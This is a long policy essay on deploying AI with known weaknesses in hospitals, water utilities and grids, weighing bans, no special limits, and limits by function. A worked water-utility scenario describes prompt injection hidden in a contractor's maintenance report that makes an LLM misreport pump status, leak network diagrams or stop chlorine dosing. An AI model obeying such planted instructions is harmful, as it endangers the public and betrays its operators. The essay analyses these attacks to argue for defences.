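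Operators that share a model can also lose access to it at the same time. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by blocking both models for every customer. According to The Independent's *‘Dangerous’ AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon researchers about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safety rules. Security experts asked the government to reverse the order because they used the models to defend the internet. The case confirms that one flaw can affect everyone who relies on a model, but it is awkward for supporters of a general restriction because the immediate cause of the disruption was a restriction. They can reply that a restriction does much less damage if it comes before people depend on the model.

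Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which would give the sector a lead agency and a duty to report incidents. It also wants security baselines for data centres and more money for research. The group is trying to protect AI companies from attack. It does not ask for restrictions on where vulnerable models are used, so a hospital could still connect one to its medication system. Data-centre baselines would make tampering and outages less likely but would do little about prompt injection, because an attacker can hide instructions in text the model processes, such as a hospital's letters, without breaching the data centre.

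Relying on a few vendors also has a benefit, since a vendor that improves its model can protect all its customers at once. This could outweigh the added risk for weaknesses that vendors know how to fix, but it helps much less with those they can't.

### Why withdrawal gets harder

Lee asks industrial companies what they would do if an AI vendor went out of business overnight. A company could go back to its old procedures if it had kept them, but not if it had dismissed the people who knew them. The same is true if an attack forces it to switch a tool off.

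Some clinicians think this loss of skill has begun. Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* that newer clinicians are most at risk where hospitals use AI for triage. She cites her members' experience but no measurements.

Staff can also lose control of a tool while it is still running. In the National Nurses United survey, 40% of nurses at hospitals with software that predicts a patient's outcome or risks said they couldn't change its scores to reflect their own judgement. *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report (Wells and Park, 2026), describes a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who spends a week looking for someone who can override her hospital's AI scheduling system and finds no one. A plan that relies on staff to stop a tool during an attack looks doubtful if they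 can't overrule it on an ordinary day.

The cost of removing an AI system is a good reason to be careful before adopting it. An operator could also pay to keep enough trained staff and practise the manual procedure, so that it can manage without the tool. Lee prefers this approach. He also wants companies to test AI as strictly as they test control systems, and to monitor their industrial networks before they add more AI.

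Dragos sells that monitoring, so Lee has a commercial interest in recommending it. He cites Dragos's own report, in which companies with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that pay for such monitoring probably have better security in other ways too, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. His advice to keep a manual fallback is easier to trust, because it brings Dragos no obvious business.

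### The groups that want a halt

The clearest demand for a halt comes from National Nurses United, whose president called in May 2024 for "an immediate pause on implementing A.I. in health care settings". The union also wanted hospitals to stop using any tool not proven safe and equitable, a standard that few if any met, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. But its reasons have little to do with attackers. Among nurses whose employers used software to judge how ill patients were, 69% said its results didn't match their own assessments. The union also believes that hospitals use AI to justify employing too few nurses, an issue in which it has an obvious interest.

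In 2026, the nurses' union takes a less absolute position than the word "pause" suggests. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union accepts that AI could help nurses. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the union has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not stopped hospitals from using them.

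Dan O'Dowd, founder of a software-safety campaign called the Dawn Project, goes further. "We must reject hallucinating AIs," he told Computer Weekly, and he wants critical infrastructure to meet the security standards of nuclear systems. Hallucinations are false answers that a model gives without any attacker's help, so he too is mainly worried about reliability. O'Dowd also runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for safety-critical equipment.

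Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, come closest to calling for a halt on security grounds. The institute's *The Rush to A.I. Threatens National Security* warns against deploying AI across critical infrastructure while ignoring its "core technical vulnerabilities". Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI in safety-critical and defence systems should meet the risk thresholds that engineers already apply to other technology in those settings. That would exclude any system that couldn't meet them. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) suggest in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models may need to be kept away from military AI altogether.

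Other prominent critics have asked for less. In October 2026, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned of future damage to "our exposed critical infrastructure", according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. They wanted developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet, but did not ask hospitals or utilities to stop using AI. The same month, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend one tool, SMART, until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. The FAA expanded SMART anyway.

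### The objection that all software is flawed

Hospitals and utilities already run a lot of software with known flaws, including old equipment that will never get another patch. If a known weakness were enough to keep a system out, they would have to switch off much of what they own. A rule that applied only to AI would avoid this, but it would treat an AI tool more harshly than an older program that is just as easy to attack.

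Supporters of a restriction can reply by limiting it to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in practice, in functions where failure would be grave. Security specialists already rank flaws this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation judges risk by combining threat, vulnerability and consequence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that AI and security companies urged every organisation to fix its "highest-risk weaknesses". The EU's coming ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities shows that lawmakers can write such a rule without banning all software.

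Under the narrower rule, a clinic could not use an AI assistant if a letter from a stranger could alter its medication orders. A power company could keep a model that predicts generator faults. It could also keep an old pump controller with a known flaw if no attacker could reach it.

This answers the objection that the rule would ban everything, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the rule is unfair, because some old equipment is both easy to reach and dangerous. O'Dowd would hold that equipment to the same standard. A more practical answer is that a hospital can decline a new tool without interrupting anything, whereas removing an old system could cut off care. That is a fair reason to be stricter with new systems, except when the new tool would replace something even less secure.

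The narrower rule also gives up much of the original position. The clinic could comply without fixing the model, by letting the assistant summarise letters but not draft orders. The restriction would then be nearly the same as limits by function. The main remaining difference is that a general restriction puts the burden of proof on the clinic, so the tool stays off until the clinic shows that an attacker can't use the weakness to cause grave harm. The narrower rule also wouldn't satisfy the nurses, because it wouldn't cover a tool that misjudges patients without an attacker's help.

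## The case against special limits on AI

At its strongest, the case against special limits starts with the harm caused by delay. If a clinic has to keep an AI tool switched off until it can prove the tool safe, patients go without it, including some whose tumours it would have caught. Households likewise suffer power cuts that a model would have predicted. Opponents of special limits also argue that hospitals and utilities already run insecure systems, so an AI tool only has to improve on present practice, and that attackers already use AI, so defenders who can't use it will fall behind. They add that rules written for one generation of models are out of date by the next, and that approval procedures favour large companies, which can afford them. In their view, staff who can't get an approved tool will use an unapproved one, which is worse. They conclude that operators should apply their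 ordinary security duties to AI and face no extra restrictions.

### Who makes the argument

The Trump administration objects to AI regulation in general terms. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan as clearly deregulatory. The White House repeated the objection to "overly burdensome regulation" in Executive Order 14409. The administration also prefers voluntary measures for infrastructure. In November 2026 its AI task force discussed how operators could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

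Security companies make a more practical case. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security field. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-enabled defences for industrial networks, and keeping services running during disruptions. The coalition's members stand to profit from much of this. The coalition, which calls itself a group of "leading cybersecurity vendors", was founded by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable. ABI Research reported that a lobbying firm represented it at its launch in 2022.

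The coalition doesn't oppose mandatory rules in principle. In October it asked CISA to set binding security requirements for operational technology in federal agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

Travis Rosiek, an executive at Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery software, wrote in SC Media in September 2026 that organisations "should not pause AI adoption", but added that they cannot deploy autonomous tools without "clear controls, visibility, and recovery plans". A hospital that took his advice would have to work out what data and networks each AI system can reach and what it can change, then rehearse attacks on it. Rosiek would leave each organisation to impose these conditions on itself.

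### What waiting costs

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious. They can expect blame if they approve a harmful tool, but hardly anyone notices when a patient dies because a helpful tool is still awaiting approval.

Suppose an image-reading tool would find 20 cancers a year that a hospital's radiologists miss, and a successful attack would hide 100 cancers before anyone noticed. The tool would find more cancers than it hid as long as attacks succeeded less than once every five years. These numbers are invented, but a known weakness is not by itself enough reason to restrict a tool. The same calculation is much harder for a tool that controls part of a power grid, because one attack could cut off a whole region and there is little experience from which to estimate how often attacks would succeed. In both cases, the result also depends on how much the tool really helps.

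The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include energy, water and healthcare companies, also warns about delay, stating that "Every change carries some risk. So does inaction" (Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*). However, the alliance was discussing technology upgrades in general, and it also called for careful testing and staged rollouts.

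Many delays in adopting AI have nothing to do with AI-specific rules. Sunny Kumar, a venture capitalist, says in TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* that purchasing, security clearances and long sales cycles can hold up a hospital's adoption "for months or years". In a Cisco survey of 1,000 professionals, about 40% called cybersecurity concerns a major obstacle to industrial AI, according to Digital Watch's *Cisco report highlights cybersecurity risks and benefits of industrial AI*. A rule that made the tools more secure might lead some of the respondents' companies to adopt them sooner.

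### Present systems are insecure too

In 2026 attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet, and that some had default passwords or none at all. An AI tool that spotted the intruders might have made those systems safer even if it had weaknesses of its own.

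Old equipment is also hard to fix. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators can't easily replace many old industrial systems and sometimes can't even isolate them from the rest of the network. He calls the OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations excellent advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. On this view, requiring perfect security from new tools does nothing to fix the least secure equipment, which is already in use.

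The comparison with present practice is fair when an AI tool replaces something worse, but operators often add AI to the equipment they already have. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial companies by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It found that 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could.

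A water company that adds such a tool to a pump with a default password gives attackers a second way in. The company should compare its plant with and without the tool. It should also consider what happens if the tool fails, because few plants could operate by hand for long. In a SANS survey that the coalition cites, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

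### Defending a plant is different from running it

There is good reason to think attackers use AI. NSA guidance from October 2026 describes adversaries using it to automate reconnaissance and write attack code faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents reported malware that adapts to avoid detection, and only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. The 58% figure is less certain because victims can't always tell whether AI produced the malware.

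In an open letter, AI and security companies urged every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and called for AI-powered defence that infrastructure operators can use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window*. Martin Riley of the British security firm Bridewell says that companies without AI in their defences "are falling behind attackers who are already using it". Bridewell and many of the letter's signatories sell AI or security services, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but they may still be right.

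The need for AI in cyber defence is a strong objection to a broad ban on AI with known weaknesses, because such a ban would stop AI from detecting threats and monitoring networks. But it doesn't establish a need for AI that controls pumps or turbines. Most defensive AI in industrial networks monitors activity and issues warnings. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by two security vendors, in which the most common uses were threat detection (33.8%) and network monitoring (31.5%). Only 5% of respondents had an AI agent in full use for security. A rule that only stopped AI from sending commands to machinery would still allow detection and monitoring.

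Some defensive tools act automatically, however. In Bridewell's survey of 600 British infrastructure security staff, 36% used AI to automate their response to incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. An automatic response might disconnect an infected laptop in an office, but disconnecting a controller in a power station could stop a turbine. An attacker who tricked the tool into doing that wouldn't need to break into the controller. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a tool counts as defence or control.

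Respondents to the SANS survey said the main limits on using AI for defence were a lack of AI skills or resources and doubts about whether AI can be trusted. This gives little support to the idea that regulation is holding defenders back. But few AI-specific restrictions exist so far, and a strict one could become a serious obstacle.

### Outdated rules and the cost of approval

Rosiek writes that rigid checklists "become obsolete before the ink dries". Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, says hospitals designed their approval procedures for predictive AI, "one use case at a time", and that this doesn't work for generative AI. A hospital can test whether an image-reading model finds tumours, but doctors may use a chatbot for many different jobs.

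How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it requires. A rule that made vendors filter out certain phrases would soon be useless, but one that made pumps reject any pressure their pipes can't bear would make sense whichever model chose the pressure. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends that control systems reject values outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast values can change, and that a person be required to approve safety-related changes. Rosiek also favors "flexible, outcome-focused risk thresholds". Their advice is a good argument against badly written rules but not against all rules, especially since prompt injection has lasted through several generations of models.

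The claim that regulation favours large firms rests mainly on fixed costs. If an approval costs $500,000, a vendor with a thousand hospital customers will barely notice, but a vendor with three may go out of business. If tests must be repeated, the vendor pays again whenever its model changes. Losing small vendors could even make infrastructure less secure, because more hospitals would depend on the same model and share its flaws.

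All of this is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report, offers some indirect support, finding that differences in resources among infrastructure operators strongly affect both their prospects of adopting AI and their ability to manage its risks. A small water company would therefore struggle if it had to run an approval procedure itself. But it would also struggle to test a model, so it might benefit from a rule that required the vendor to do so.

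Lawmakers can also put the burden on companies that can afford it. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require developers of certain foundation models to submit them to the NSA before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The cost would fall mostly on large AI companies, not on a start-up that builds a medical scribe on someone else's model. But like the existing voluntary review, this one would cover dangerous abilities and not how easily someone could manipulate the model.

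### Staff who use unapproved tools

Some hospital staff already use AI tools without permission, a practice known as shadow AI. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI products for healthcare, surveyed 518 American health workers and administrators. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used an unauthorised tool and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Healthcare Dive reports that 45% of care providers cited a faster workflow as a reason, while 27% said the unauthorised tool worked better or that no approved one existed.

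In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 357 Swedish doctors about AI in their work, conducted between December 2023 and January 2024. Unexpectedly, some doctors described using tools their employers hadn't approved, mostly ChatGPT on personal accounts. Their uses included second opinions, documentation and messages to patients. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common the practice is. The researchers advise hospitals not to rely on prohibition alone.

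These findings show that unapproved use happens, but not that bans cause it. Many hospitals seem to have no clear policy on AI. In a March 2026 poll of 355 American doctors and nurses, 48% used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. In another survey, 72% of 250 healthcare leaders said their organisations at least occasionally deployed AI agents without formal approval from the IT department (TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026)). Imprivata, which sells access-control software, commissioned that survey. To test whether bans push staff towards unapproved tools, researchers would need to compare hospitals that forbid AI with similar ones that provide it.

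Unapproved AI tools are sometimes less dangerous than approved ones. A chatbot on a doctor's phone may expose patient data, and the hospital can't monitor its advice, but it has no access to the hospital's medication system. An approved assistant that can draft orders could do more damage if someone manipulated it.

A hospital can reduce unapproved use by giving staff a safer alternative. Mount Sinai is expanding access to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini through its own login system, and it could do this while still keeping those tools away from medication orders. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that slow hospitals push doctors towards unapproved tools, but they warn that patients may reject technology introduced without their trust. They cite an English health data platform run with the American company Palantir. The health service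 credits the platform with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres, yet roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records over about four months in 2026.

The argument about unapproved tools is weaker for grid controls. An engineer can paste a fault log into a chatbot, but connecting a personal account to a turbine controller is much harder.

### Whether ordinary security duties are enough

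Adoption without special limits works only if operators carry out their ordinary security duties, and many don't. A US government audit in September found that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked operational technology and similar devices. In Bridewell's survey, 46% of British infrastructure organisations said they complied with the government's main framework for assessing cyber security.

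Operators have done even less about AI. In the survey Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation or tampering, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service.

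Opponents of special limits can argue that governments should enforce existing security duties, which would make old equipment more secure as well as AI. Enforcement would help a great deal with default passwords and forgotten devices, but less with prompt injection, which duties built around patches tend not to cover.

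## The case for limits by function

Supporters of limits by function assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's, so they base the limits on what the model could do if that happened. They would let an operator use a model that could at worst write a misleading summary, but if the model could poison a water supply, the operator would have to remove the permissions that make this possible or do without the model.

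Engineers already treat other unreliable parts this way. A boiler has a relief valve that opens at a set pressure whether or not the thermostat works. The valve doesn't make the thermostat more reliable, but it keeps a broken thermostat from bursting the boiler.

Limits by function don't depend on a fix for prompt injection, and an inspector can check whether an operator has followed them. CSET reports that many infrastructure operators have a "compliance culture", in which they either meet a requirement or don't. Pass-or-fail rules suit AI models badly because a model's output is probabilistic. An inspector can check whether a model is connected to a chlorine pump, even though nobody can certify that the model will never obey a planted instruction.

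American cybersecurity policy has moved in a similar direction. The acting head of CISA considers major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable, and the government now emphasizes resilience over prevention, according to *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026).

Another argument for limits does not depend on attackers. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures and with crises their training did not prepare them for. They propose "bounded autonomy", with four kinds of oversight that depend on a task's complexity, its risk and the potential severity of the consequences. If they are right, a permission that seems harmless on an ordinary day could be too broad during a flood or a blackout.

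### What nine security agencies recommend

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed official version of this position. CISA and Australia's ASD published it on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology controls physical equipment, so the guidance applies to a waterworks or a hospital's ventilation controls but not directly to patient records.

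The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Decide who is responsible for the system, and test it away from the live plant before using it there.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way for the system to fail.

The NSA, one of the nine agencies, states the second principle more strictly in its own announcement, telling operators to "only integrate AI when there are clear benefits that outweigh the risks" (NSA, 2025). This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the tool, as a general restriction would.

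The table below shows where the agencies place AI in the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the business networks. The waterworks examples are illustrations, and the uses of AI come from the guidance.

| Level | What is there | Example at a waterworks | Typical AI uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and machinery | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Supplies data for training models |
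| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the pump's speed | Small models that detect anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control-room screen for chlorination | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of the plant's readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing, work orders | LLMs and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

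A model's level is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, which depends on whether any of its output can reach the machinery without a person or a fixed rule to stop it. An LLM in the office at level 4 is as dangerous as one beside the pump if it can send commands down to level 1.

CISA and its partners write that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in an industrial plant. They mean physical safety, so the advice covers decisions that could injure someone or damage property, but not the scheduling of routine repairs. Their reason is that LLMs are unreliable and sometimes invent facts. They list prompt injection separately, as a security risk, so their advice would still apply if someone solved prompt injection.

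The agencies are more flexible about other kinds of AI. They say operators should "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", meaning that a person should normally take part in the decision. Where a model does control equipment directly, they urge caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor's reading conflicts with the model's output.

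Their advice on data flows is probably the most useful against prompt injection. They say the plant should push data to the AI system "without granting persistent inbound access". When data has to reach the business network, they prefer a one-way transfer. A model that receives a copy of the plant's readings through a one-way link can misinterpret them, but it can't send anything back.

The agencies want failsafe mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before the plant switches over, and add AI failures to their emergency plans.

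The agencies state that their guidance does not "impose requirements" and that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". A utility that lets an LLM run its chlorine pumps may break one of the binding rules on products or power grids, but it can ignore the guidance without penalty. The wording also leaves a lot to the operator's judgment, because "limit" doesn't mean "forbid" and the agencies don't list functions that AI must never perform.

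### Deciding what would be unacceptable

Before limiting a model to harmless functions, an operator has to decide how much harm is too much. Under MITRE's 2023 proposal, regulators would make this decision first by setting a threshold of unacceptable consequences. They would then use the threshold to decide whether AI belongs in a function at all and how much security it needs there. Chris Sledjeski wrote the proposal to help Congress set priorities if it decides to regulate.

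He bases it on an order that President Obama signed in 2013, which required officials to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects. For AI, officials would start with the sectors that depend on it, identify the functions it supports there, and keep those whose disruption would meet that threshold. They would then apply security requirements to the hardware and software behind those functions. The disruption scenarios needn't be detailed, because officials only have to judge the rough scale of the harm.

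The threshold could be based on deaths, economic losses or the loss of an essential national function. Sledjeski admits that any number would be somewhat arbitrary and suggests reusing thresholds the government already has. That would be consistent, but those thresholds are meant for national emergencies. Contaminated water in a town of 3,000 people or a fatal overdose in one hospital might never reach them. Utilities and hospitals would need their own, lower thresholds.

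MITRE also gives good reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will be enough. After a decade of voluntary cybersecurity standards, American infrastructure sectors still had no common minimum. The sectors that had made the most progress, such as electricity, tended to be those with a history of security regulation, though they may have had other advantages too.

### Safeguards before dependence

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the timing of safeguards matters as much as their content. They compare AI with the internet, noting that utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think the same pattern is repeating with higher stakes, because a failed AI control system could leave a city without power or water.

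They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or return to the old way of working. Fixing a badly designed system could then become "prohibitively costly". Their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies draw on established practice for adopting new technology safely. They want these measures in place now, while companies are still building the systems and have money and reasons to make them resilient.

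Pendleton and colleagues want utilities to benefit from AI, but doubt that the benefits will last unless the technology meets ordinary standards of resilience. The comparison with the internet suits this position. Remote access let operators monitor distant equipment, which few would now give up, but many utilities are still paying for connections whose designers didn't consider attackers. Including a one-way link in the original design would have been much cheaper.

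AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, according to the paper. Data centres need electricity and water, and operators need telecommunications to reach models that run there. A utility that relies on a remote model could lose access to it during a blackout, when its staff most need help, so a manual fallback is useful even without an attack.

### One model, three jobs at a water utility

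Suppose a water utility buys an LLM system and considers three jobs for it. In each job, the system reads service reports from the company that maintains the utility's pumps. Suppose also that an attacker has broken into that company's email account and can add hidden text to the reports without needing access to the utility's own network.

**Reading maintenance logs.** The model compares service reports with past sensor readings and lists the equipment that needs attention. An attacker could hide text in a report that makes the model describe a failing chlorine pump as recently overhauled, leading a planner to postpone the repair. The attacker would have delayed the repair but couldn't choose when the pump fails. If the model can also send email, the attacker might make it send out the plant's network diagrams, which CISA and its partners rank among the data most valuable to attackers.

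A one-way link contains most of this risk, because the model works on a copy of the plant's data and has no route back to the machinery. The utility also blocks the model from sending email or opening web pages, and sets fixed inspection dates for important pumps that staff can't cancel because of a summary. A pump might still fail between inspections, but a waterworks should have a spare anyway.

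**Advising an operator.** The model also sees live readings and suggests how much chlorine to add. The hidden text states that the chlorine sensor has read too low since its last service, so low readings are nothing to worry about. The model advises against raising the dose, the operator agrees, and the town receives water with too little chlorine to kill germs. The attacker now influences a decision that takes effect within hours. A person who read the same claim in a contractor's report might also believe it, but the model makes the claim harder to question because it may present the claim as its own analysis without mentioning the report.

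The most useful measure here is a second chlorine reading that reaches the operator without passing through the model. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The operator should also enter the dose by hand, and the pump's controller should reject any dose outside fixed limits.

It isn't clear whether the guidance would allow this job. The operator formally makes the safety decision, but the agencies warn that giving decision makers false information can lead to unsafe conditions. A cautious utility would not use the LLM for dosing advice.

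If the model controls the dosing pumps, it sends its chosen dose straight to the pumps' controller. An attacker who hides instructions in a service report could then make the model stop adding chlorine to the town's water at two in the morning, and people might drink the water before anyone notices.

Fixed limits in the controller that the model can't change would prevent the worst of this. A separate sensor in the outgoing pipe could also return the pump to conventional control if the chlorine level drifted. But the attacker could still hold the dose at the lowest permitted value on a day when dirty river water needs much more. To stop that, the utility would have to make the limits vary with water quality. Fixed rules would then determine most of the dosing, and the LLM would add very little.

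A conventional controller can already adjust the chlorine dose to the flow and the measured chlorine level by following programmed instructions. Machine-learning systems instead apply patterns from their training data, in ways that people can't always predict. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes this difference as an underappreciated risk. Supporters of limits by function would therefore almost certainly refuse to give this job to a machine-learning system.

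The model has the same weakness in all three jobs, so a rule based only on that weakness would have to set the same limits for the maintenance list and the chlorine pump.

### People who approve advice without checking it

Many limits by function rely on a person to approve what the model proposes. But an operator who has seen hundreds of good suggestions will probably stop checking the instrument readings before accepting the next one. Suppose the model makes 40 suggestions per shift and one in 2,000 is dangerous. The operator would see a dangerous one about once every 50 shifts, and could miss it if they had stopped checking.

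CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information when the AI does, and that false alarms can distract them. They don't report how often this happens in industrial plants. The hospital evidence isn't encouraging, since breast-imaging specialists missed many fake mammograms even when their only task was to find them.

One reply is that approval shouldn't be the only barrier. The limits on the chlorine pump work even if the operator isn't paying attention. The utility can also ask for approval less often by letting a conventional controller make small changes and having operators decide only on large ones. And it can test its staff by adding harmless false suggestions to training exercises. If operators catch only half of them, the utility knows that their approval provides little protection.

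These replies work better for pumps than for medication. A pump has a range of safe doses that an engineer can write into its controller. A hospital's ordering system can reject an absurd dose of a blood thinner, but it may miss a doubled dose that would be normal for another patient. The doctor has to catch that error, so limits by function protect patients less when a harmful order looks like an ordinary one.

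Over-reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails, CISA and its partners warn. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives an example from older technology. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American states had to call retired programmers back to work because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, a language that few younger programmers had learned.

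RAND proposes a reserve of trained workers who could keep essential services running if AI systems were hacked or shut down. Governments would pay for training places and encourage experienced staff to stay, and reservists would renew their qualifications and take part in drills. Because a reserve costs money and looks wasteful until it is needed, RAND doubts that markets would provide a large enough one and wants governments to coordinate it.

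The agencies recommend keeping people involved in decisions partly so that they stay trained for emergencies. This only works if they make the decisions themselves, because an operator who accepts every suggestion gets very little practice.

### Small utilities without the staff

A water company that serves a few thousand people usually can't employ staff to separate its networks, monitor its models and test them against attack, as a large power company can. CSET, whose workshop was partly funded by Microsoft, found large differences between operators in money, technical staff and usable data, with water companies among those with fewer resources. Small operators also have little say in industry standards, which can leave them with recommendations they lack the means to carry out.

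The nine agencies' guidance has some of this problem. The agencies want operators to keep an inventory of AI components, log inputs and outputs, run simulated attacks and involve both the chief executive and the head of information security. In a water authority with one employee, that person would have to fill both roles and do all the other work.

Such an authority can still adopt the simplest limit and keep the model disconnected from the plant. An employee could copy maintenance records to an office computer once a week and let the model read them there. That costs almost nothing and gives an attacker no route to the pumps. Reading maintenance records is the safest of the three jobs at the water utility and the easiest for a small operator to secure.

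However, the authority would miss some benefits. CSET warns that small operators must not fall behind in using AI to detect attacks, and detection needs current data from the plant. A one-way link could supply that data, but someone would have to install and maintain the equipment.

Larger organisations could help small utilities. CSET favours mutual assistance, in which operators lend each other staff in an emergency or share the work of vetting products. American electricity companies already have such a programme for cyber incidents. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress pay for security work in vulnerable sectors, including local utilities. Vendors could also sell the log reader with its one-way link built in, so that each small utility wouldn't have to design its own.

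If none of this help arrives, the resource gap is a reason for small utilities to give AI fewer functions than large ones do, but it doesn't justify letting them connect a model without protection, because their customers need safe water too.

### Jobs that grow after approval

A utility may approve a model to read logs, then find it so useful that it lets the model advise operators. A year later, a manager who wants to save on night shifts may suggest letting it run the pumps. Each step looks small and seems justified by the model's good record, which mostly covers days when nobody was attacking. That record gives little idea of what the model would do with control of the pumps if an attacker took over the model.

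AI's role in infrastructure appears to be expanding. OpenMined says operators' uses range from data dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell more devices with AI that can modify controls. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and pointed to a risk in their "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

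The best protection is to build the limit into equipment as well as policy. A manager can quickly change a policy, and a vendor can add a feature in a software update, but neither can send a command back through a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Someone would have to buy and install a new connection, which gives engineers and regulators a chance to object. The utility can also require separate approval for each new permission, as it would for a new system, and bar vendors in its contracts from switching on AI features without its consent.

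A model's importance can grow even if its permissions stay the same. If the water utility stops inspecting its pumps because the model's maintenance summaries have always been right, a false summary can do far more damage than it could have when the utility approved the tool. No network link would prevent this. The utility would have to answer MITRE's question about unacceptable consequences again every year or so, based on how its staff now use the model's output.

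## Can the weaknesses be fixed?

A rule that keeps AI systems out "until the weaknesses are fixed" becomes a permanent ban if no fix is coming. A complete fix for prompt injection looks unlikely with the current kind of language model. But attackers succeed against the best models much less often than they did a year ago, so whether the rule becomes a ban depends largely on how rare successful attacks must be for a hospital or utility to accept the risk.

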